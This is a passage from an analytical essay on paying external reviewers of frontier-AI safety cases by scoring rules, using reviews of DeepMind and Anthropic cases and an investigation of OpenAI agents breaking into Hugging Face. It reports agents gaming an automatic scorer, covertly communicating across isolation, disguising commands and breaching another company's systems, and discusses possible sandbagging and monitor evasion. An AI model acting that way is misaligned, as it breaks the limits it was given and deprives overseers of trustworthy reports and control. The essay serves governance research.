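*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) suggests testing forecasters on events between these extremes. Abaluck wants AI systems with access to developers' code and research notes to forecast disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people. Before regulators rely on those forecasts, the systems would have to accurately forecast more frequent events, including security incidents short of disaster and the test scores of unreleased models. They would also have to do better than human forecasters without inside information.

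This would expose forecasters who are bad at everything. But the tournament showed how well a forecaster can do on common questions by extending a trend, and a kind of disaster that has never happened has no trend to extend. A good record on security incidents would be more reassuring if the forecaster had predicted some departures from the trend, or had explained in advance how a small incident could grow into a large one.

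The forecaster with the best record also tends to do less well later than that record suggests, because some of the best scores are due to luck. Abaluck allows for this in his own comparison of language models by choosing a model for each period from earlier scores only, then measuring how it does. A payer could likewise use one set of cases to choose reviewers and another to measure how good they are.

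### Did the money matter?

Neither Replication Markets nor the persuasion tournament had an unpaid comparison group, so their accuracy can't be credited to payment. The volunteers may have forecast just as well without pay. The prizes may also have made them careful, or attracted people who were already good at forecasting and expected to win.

The comparison between Replication Markets and repliCATS doesn't settle this. The teams used different participants and methods, so a gap of five percentage points could come from any of these differences, or from luck. Holzmeister and colleagues collected forecasts in a survey before the same people traded for money. But traders could see one another's prices and had already thought about the studies, so an improvement between the survey and the market couldn't be attributed to payment alone.

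The sums were also small. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* advertised more than $100,000 in prizes for an expected 500 forecasters, or roughly $200 each for work spread over most of a year. That might persuade someone to take part, but it would hardly pay them to read hundreds of papers carefully. Safety reviewers would have far more money at stake, and many would do the work for a living.

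An experiment on payment would be easy to design but expensive to run. The organisers could randomly assign half the forecasters a flat fee and pay the rest according to their scores. Suppose paying by score raised the share of correct classifications from 70% to 75%. If the two groups judged different claims, each group would need about 640 tested claims for the difference to reach two standard errors. SCORE replicated claims from only 164 papers. Fewer claims would be enough if both groups judged the same ones, since a hard claim would then affect both groups.

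Participants in such an experiment would still have nothing to gain from a favourable forecast. To imitate a reviewer who wants repeat business, the organisers could promise some participants a bonus whenever their forecast for a claim was above a threshold. They could then test whether scoring reduced the resulting bias, and how large the score-based payment had to be, compared with the bonus, to do so.

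## Case reports from reviews of AI safety cases

Reviewers of AI safety cases have so far published their verdicts in words, with hardly any probabilities, whereas the volunteers in Replication Markets gave a probability for every claim they judged. The reviewers' reports are still the best evidence of what a scored fee would have to reward and how hard it would be to check whether a reviewer was right.

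### Reviewing DeepMind's case from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, gives the fullest account of how a review works. DeepMind had argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and had used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

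The six reviewers worked mainly from what DeepMind had published. The company clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. Over the three months, they spent about four person-months checking the logic step by step, working out how the model could do damage, and writing three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against parts of the safety case.

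The reviewers found other gaps besides the undefined "severe harm". They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android and Chrome. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but its engineers would spend those months trying to improve planning and awareness of context, because these abilities also make a model more useful. The case also didn't rule out that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests.

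The reviewers also rated how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not show expert stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. They chose not to publish numerical estimates because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

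The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. This approach is good for finding flaws but poor for estimating a probability. A payer who wanted both could pay one team to look for flaws and other people to estimate the risk after reading the team's findings.

The reviewers' notes from their first reading already contained much of what they eventually wrote up. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing information. Doing so would have saved weeks of work, but a contract that pays reviewers for estimating the probability of harm has no obvious way to pay them for sending a case back.

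### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which contain much the same kind of argument as a safety case. Anthropic gave METR far more access than DeepMind gave its reviewers. For example, Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and answered dozens of questions.

This access changed what Anthropic published. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thoughts. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones,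 and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

METR uses words such as "agree", "mostly agree" and "uncertain" to grade its agreement with each claim. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". A payer couldn't score that phrase, because one reader might take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another 1 in 100,000.

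METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was right to count this as evidence, but payment by result requires the forecast to come before the outcome. If a system has a 0.10 probability of an incident over 12 months and the risk is constant, a reviewer who reports after three months without an incident should put the probability for the remaining nine months at about 0.076. The contract would have to start the scoring period after the report, or it would partly pay reviewers for what they already knew.

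A later review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. According to the review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "less than 50%", so even if everyone had chosen it, the probability could still have been 0.49, almost ten times the approval threshold in the running example. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

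Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries of these conversations. But a company that questions only the people who gave worrying answers is likely to shift the result toward lower answers, even without strong pressure.

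METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It still agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't use it. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Developers also decide whether a review happens. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

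### Probabilities from a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues quantified doubts about a safety case for the claim that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates, consider one another's answers and then revise their own. They used language models as the experts, so other people can rerun the procedure and read the panel's reasoning.

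They combined the probabilities in two ways, by adding up the doubts about each part of the argument and by multiplying the confidence in each part. With seven parts and 99.3% confidence in each, adding gives a total doubt of 4.9% and multiplying gives 4.8%, so the method hardly matters when the doubts are small. Both calculations require every part to hold, and the multiplication also treats the parts as independent. An argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might need less confidence in each.

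Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's promises of sun have been right 19 times in 20, we can be 95% confident in the next one. The panel's probabilities for AI risks have no such track record, but they could still be useful to a payer. To design a contract that rewards effort, the payer needs to estimate what a reviewer would believe before reading the case. The payer could publish the panel's figure and pay human reviewers only for improving on it.

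### OpenAI's safety cases and embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

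A safety case for training covers harm that occurs before deployment, so a payer could have an outcome to score even if the system never reaches the public. But the developer controls almost all the evidence about what happens inside its laboratory.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards on site. The protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These are ways to limit an assessor's stake in the decision, but they don't measure that stake or offset it with money.

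### Turning one claim into a question

The main claim of DeepMind's safety case is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Nobody can observe what a model could not do, and the reviewers called the words "even if misaligned" untestable. A payer can observe only whether harm occurs, so the contract might ask:

*Will an unauthorised action by Gemini 2.5 Pro, taken during the next four months of use inside Google DeepMind, cause severe harm that comes to light within two years?*

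The contract would then have to specify the details the safety case left out. The figure of 2,000 casualties below is one way to make the reviewers' "thousands" precise.

| Part of the question | DeepMind's safety case | Possible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Severe harm", undefined | One incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or more than 2,000 casualties, which would not have happened without the model's unauthorised action |
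| Period | The near future, with immediate successors covered for four months | Actions within four months of a fixed date, and harm discovered within two years |
| Exposure | "Internal deployment" | A list of teams, tools and permissions, with a minimum amount of use |
| Judge | None | Three investigators with access to the logs, who have not read the review |
| Disputes | None | The majority decides, and if records are missing the investigators state a probability |

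The limit is two years because a model could insert a software fault that does no damage until much later. With a shorter limit, the reviewer would be paid sooner, but the payment would reflect less of the harm that DeepMind's argument is about.

The number of users can affect the risk as much as the model does. If the risk is proportional to the number of users, a probability of 0.01 for all of Google becomes about 0.001 for a tenth of its staff. If DeepMind extended the model to more teams in the second month, the reviewer would need to have already given a separate forecast for the wider use, or the contract would have to cancel the score and pay a flat fee.

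The word "unauthorised" is also ambiguous. Suppose an engineer asks the model for a software update, and the update crashes millions of computers. The engineer authorised the update but not the fault in it. If the contract counts only sabotage, investigators have to work out what the model was trying to do. If it also counts mistakes, their job is easier, but the reviewer has to forecast much more than scheming. DeepMind's reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had meant to include mistakes.

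When logs are missing, the contract could instead presume that an incident occurred. This would punish a reviewer for the developer's poor record-keeping, and a reviewer who expected poor records would report a higher risk. Basing payment on the investigators' estimate of the probability that an incident occurred avoids this, as long as their estimates are right on average.

Developers could make the conversion easier by writing numerical claims. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a claim that the probability of cyber harm above a stated sum is at most a stated percentage. The reviewer could then give their own percentage for the same event.

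### What the question leaves out

METR agreed that the automation risk was low but judged the evidence for that conclusion inadequate. A fee scored on whether harm occurred would reward METR for agreeing, but would pay nothing for showing that a survey of 16 people couldn't establish that the risk was low.

Suppose the flaws in DeepMind's argument lead a reviewer to raise their estimate of severe harm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. With risks this small, the Brier payment gives them almost no reason to report the change.

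The flaws still matter because developers reuse arguments. DeepMind wrote its main claim as a template, with "model X" and "deployment Y" as placeholders. A bad argument about a weak model may do no harm until the developer applies it to a stronger one. By then, the payer will have scored the first review and rewarded the reviewers who accepted the argument.

A few of METR's disagreements with Anthropic are closer to testable forecasts. Anthropic treated Opus 4.6's score on a test of secretly completing side tasks as an approximate upper limit, whereas METR expected that further training could raise the score. METR also thought the model could probably sometimes evade monitoring without writing out its reasoning, as its predecessor had in preliminary tests. An experimenter could settle both points without waiting for an accident, and METR could have attached a probability to each.

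There are few claims like this to score. METR complained that Anthropic's report contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. To score reviewers on such predictions, a payer would first have to get developers to make them.

### Who would notice the harm

The developer will usually be the first to see an incident, if anyone does. When METR reviewed the sabotage report, Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the activity covered by its checks on Claude Code, its programming tool. If misbehaviour appears in only one session, a random 10% sample of sessions will miss it nine times out of ten. If it appears in 20 sessions, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, though the monitor still has to detect the misbehaviour. A surrogate scoring rule can correct for such misses only if the payer knows how common they are.

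In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing. A scored contract needs the same effort, because an optimistic reviewer earns the most when no incident is found.

Laws now require developers to report some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Most incidents on the act's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The list also includes a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially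 greater risk of catastrophe. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, but the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

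These rules may not cover incidents inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Californian and European laws, covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

A payer therefore can't treat the absence of an official report as proof that nothing happened. The developer first judges whether an event must be reported, and the authority that receives the report may keep it confidential. The contract would have to give the payer's investigators a copy of every report, along with records of lesser incidents that the law doesn't require developers to report.

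### Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation that followed shows that establishing an outcome can take a lot of work, even when nobody disputes that something went wrong.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test that asked each agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

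The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they returned once to ask how the company had put the data together and again because the data was incomplete. They published their report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully disguised some of their own commands. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

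They took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. That is four times the most a reviewer could earn under the Brier rule in the running example, and ten times the $40,000 of labour assumed for a review. A payer who promised to investigate every doubtful case this thoroughly would spend far more on judging the reviewers than on paying them.

Under the contract drafted for DeepMind, a reviewer who had put the risk of harm from these agents at zero would have earned the full $100,000, because nobody has reported deaths or anything close to $1 billion in losses from the break-in. A contract about unauthorised access to another company's systems would have covered the event, but a reviewer could still have disputed the result. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards for the test, so a reviewer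 who had assessed the same models with their normal safeguards could fairly say that the forecast was about a different system.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators would look at. Their remit ended on 13 July and left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, so a payer with a contract about that event would have had to rely on the company's account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

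Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. An investigator who takes no fee can therefore still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. If such an investigator also decided whether reviewers got paid, that reason could influence the payments.

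A contract can reduce the work by limiting what must be investigated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, but says that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. For example, it is much easier to establish whether an agent entered another company's systems than why it did so, and a payer who asks only whether it did can settle the question earlier.

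### Four alternatives to a scored fee

The mildest alternative is an accuracy agreement, in which the reviewer and whoever commissions the review decide in advance which of the reviewer's predictions will be checked, and publish the results. Its main advantage is that reviewers could start now, without a regulator or a large budget. METR's 2025 review recommends that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, and reviewers could do the same. A team that made 20 checkable predictions in each of four reviews a year would pass 100 predictions in the second year. That is enough to identify a forecaster who is often badly wrong on even-odds questions, but not one who is slightly wrong about rare disasters. Only the team's reputation would be at stake, and a developer that chose its own reviewers could prefer a team with a record of optimism.

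Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns and pays the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Central payment doesn't depend on seeing an outcome, and it was one of the changes that together made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. A fund would also be cheap by the industry's standards. Fifty reviews a year at $40,000 each would cost $2 million, as much as five investigations like the one at OpenAI. But a flat fee pays careless reviewers as much as careful ones, so the fund would have to check some of their work.

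Under a third proposal, the government licenses private verifiers and requires developers to hire one. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version in 2019 in which private regulators compete for clients and the government holds them to the results it wants. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. The threat of losing a licence can be a much stronger incentive than any affordable scored fee. Suppose a licence is worth $5 million in future profits, the regulator repeats one review in ten, and each repeat has a 50% chance of exposing a dishonest review. The expected penalty for lying is then $250,000, a thousand times the cost of reporting 0.05 instead of 0.10 under the Brier payment. The regulator also judges the quality of the work directly, so it doesn't need to wait for an accident.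 But verifiers who compete for developers' business have the same reason to be lenient as rating agencies do, and a regulator with only three or four verifiers may be unwilling to close one down.

Compulsory insurance would put the cost of a wrong forecast on a firm that can afford it. Suppose a developer must insure against $1 billion of harm, and a reviewer reports a probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.10. An insurer who relies on that report charges $50 million too little, before overheads and profit. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to hire reviewers who find flaws, so reviewers get repeat business by being accurate rather than agreeable. An insurer can also quote a price for a system that nobody has deployed, and the decision-maker can judge from a very high price how bad the risk is, which isn't possible with a fixed fee for blocked systems.

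The weakness of insurance is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and the insurer would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that catastrophe costs the insurer $1 million on average, a hundredth of the expected harm. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks. Insurers also pay only for harm that someone can trace to the developer, and tracing it may be at least as hard as investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

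These schemes can work together. For instance, an insurer could require a review from a licensed verifier, and a common fund could pay for it. None of them requires the reviewer to state an exact probability, so they avoid having to reward small differences in a number the payer can rarely check.

### Nobody yet pays reviewers by a scoring rule

No developer, regulator, insurer or fund is known to have paid a reviewer of an AI safety case by a scoring rule. The closest proposal may be Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), in which the government would insure developers against catastrophes and charge them according to the risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would use Prelec's Bayesian truth serum to reward honest answers. The scheme would score experts against one another rather than against what happens,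 and would not require them to review a safety case.

A trial would have to overcome some existing rules and habits. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, so someone else would have to pay. A regulator would have to exempt scored fees from any ban on contingent fees. The reviewers would also have to state probabilities, which neither DeepMind's reviewers nor METR did in their overall verdicts.
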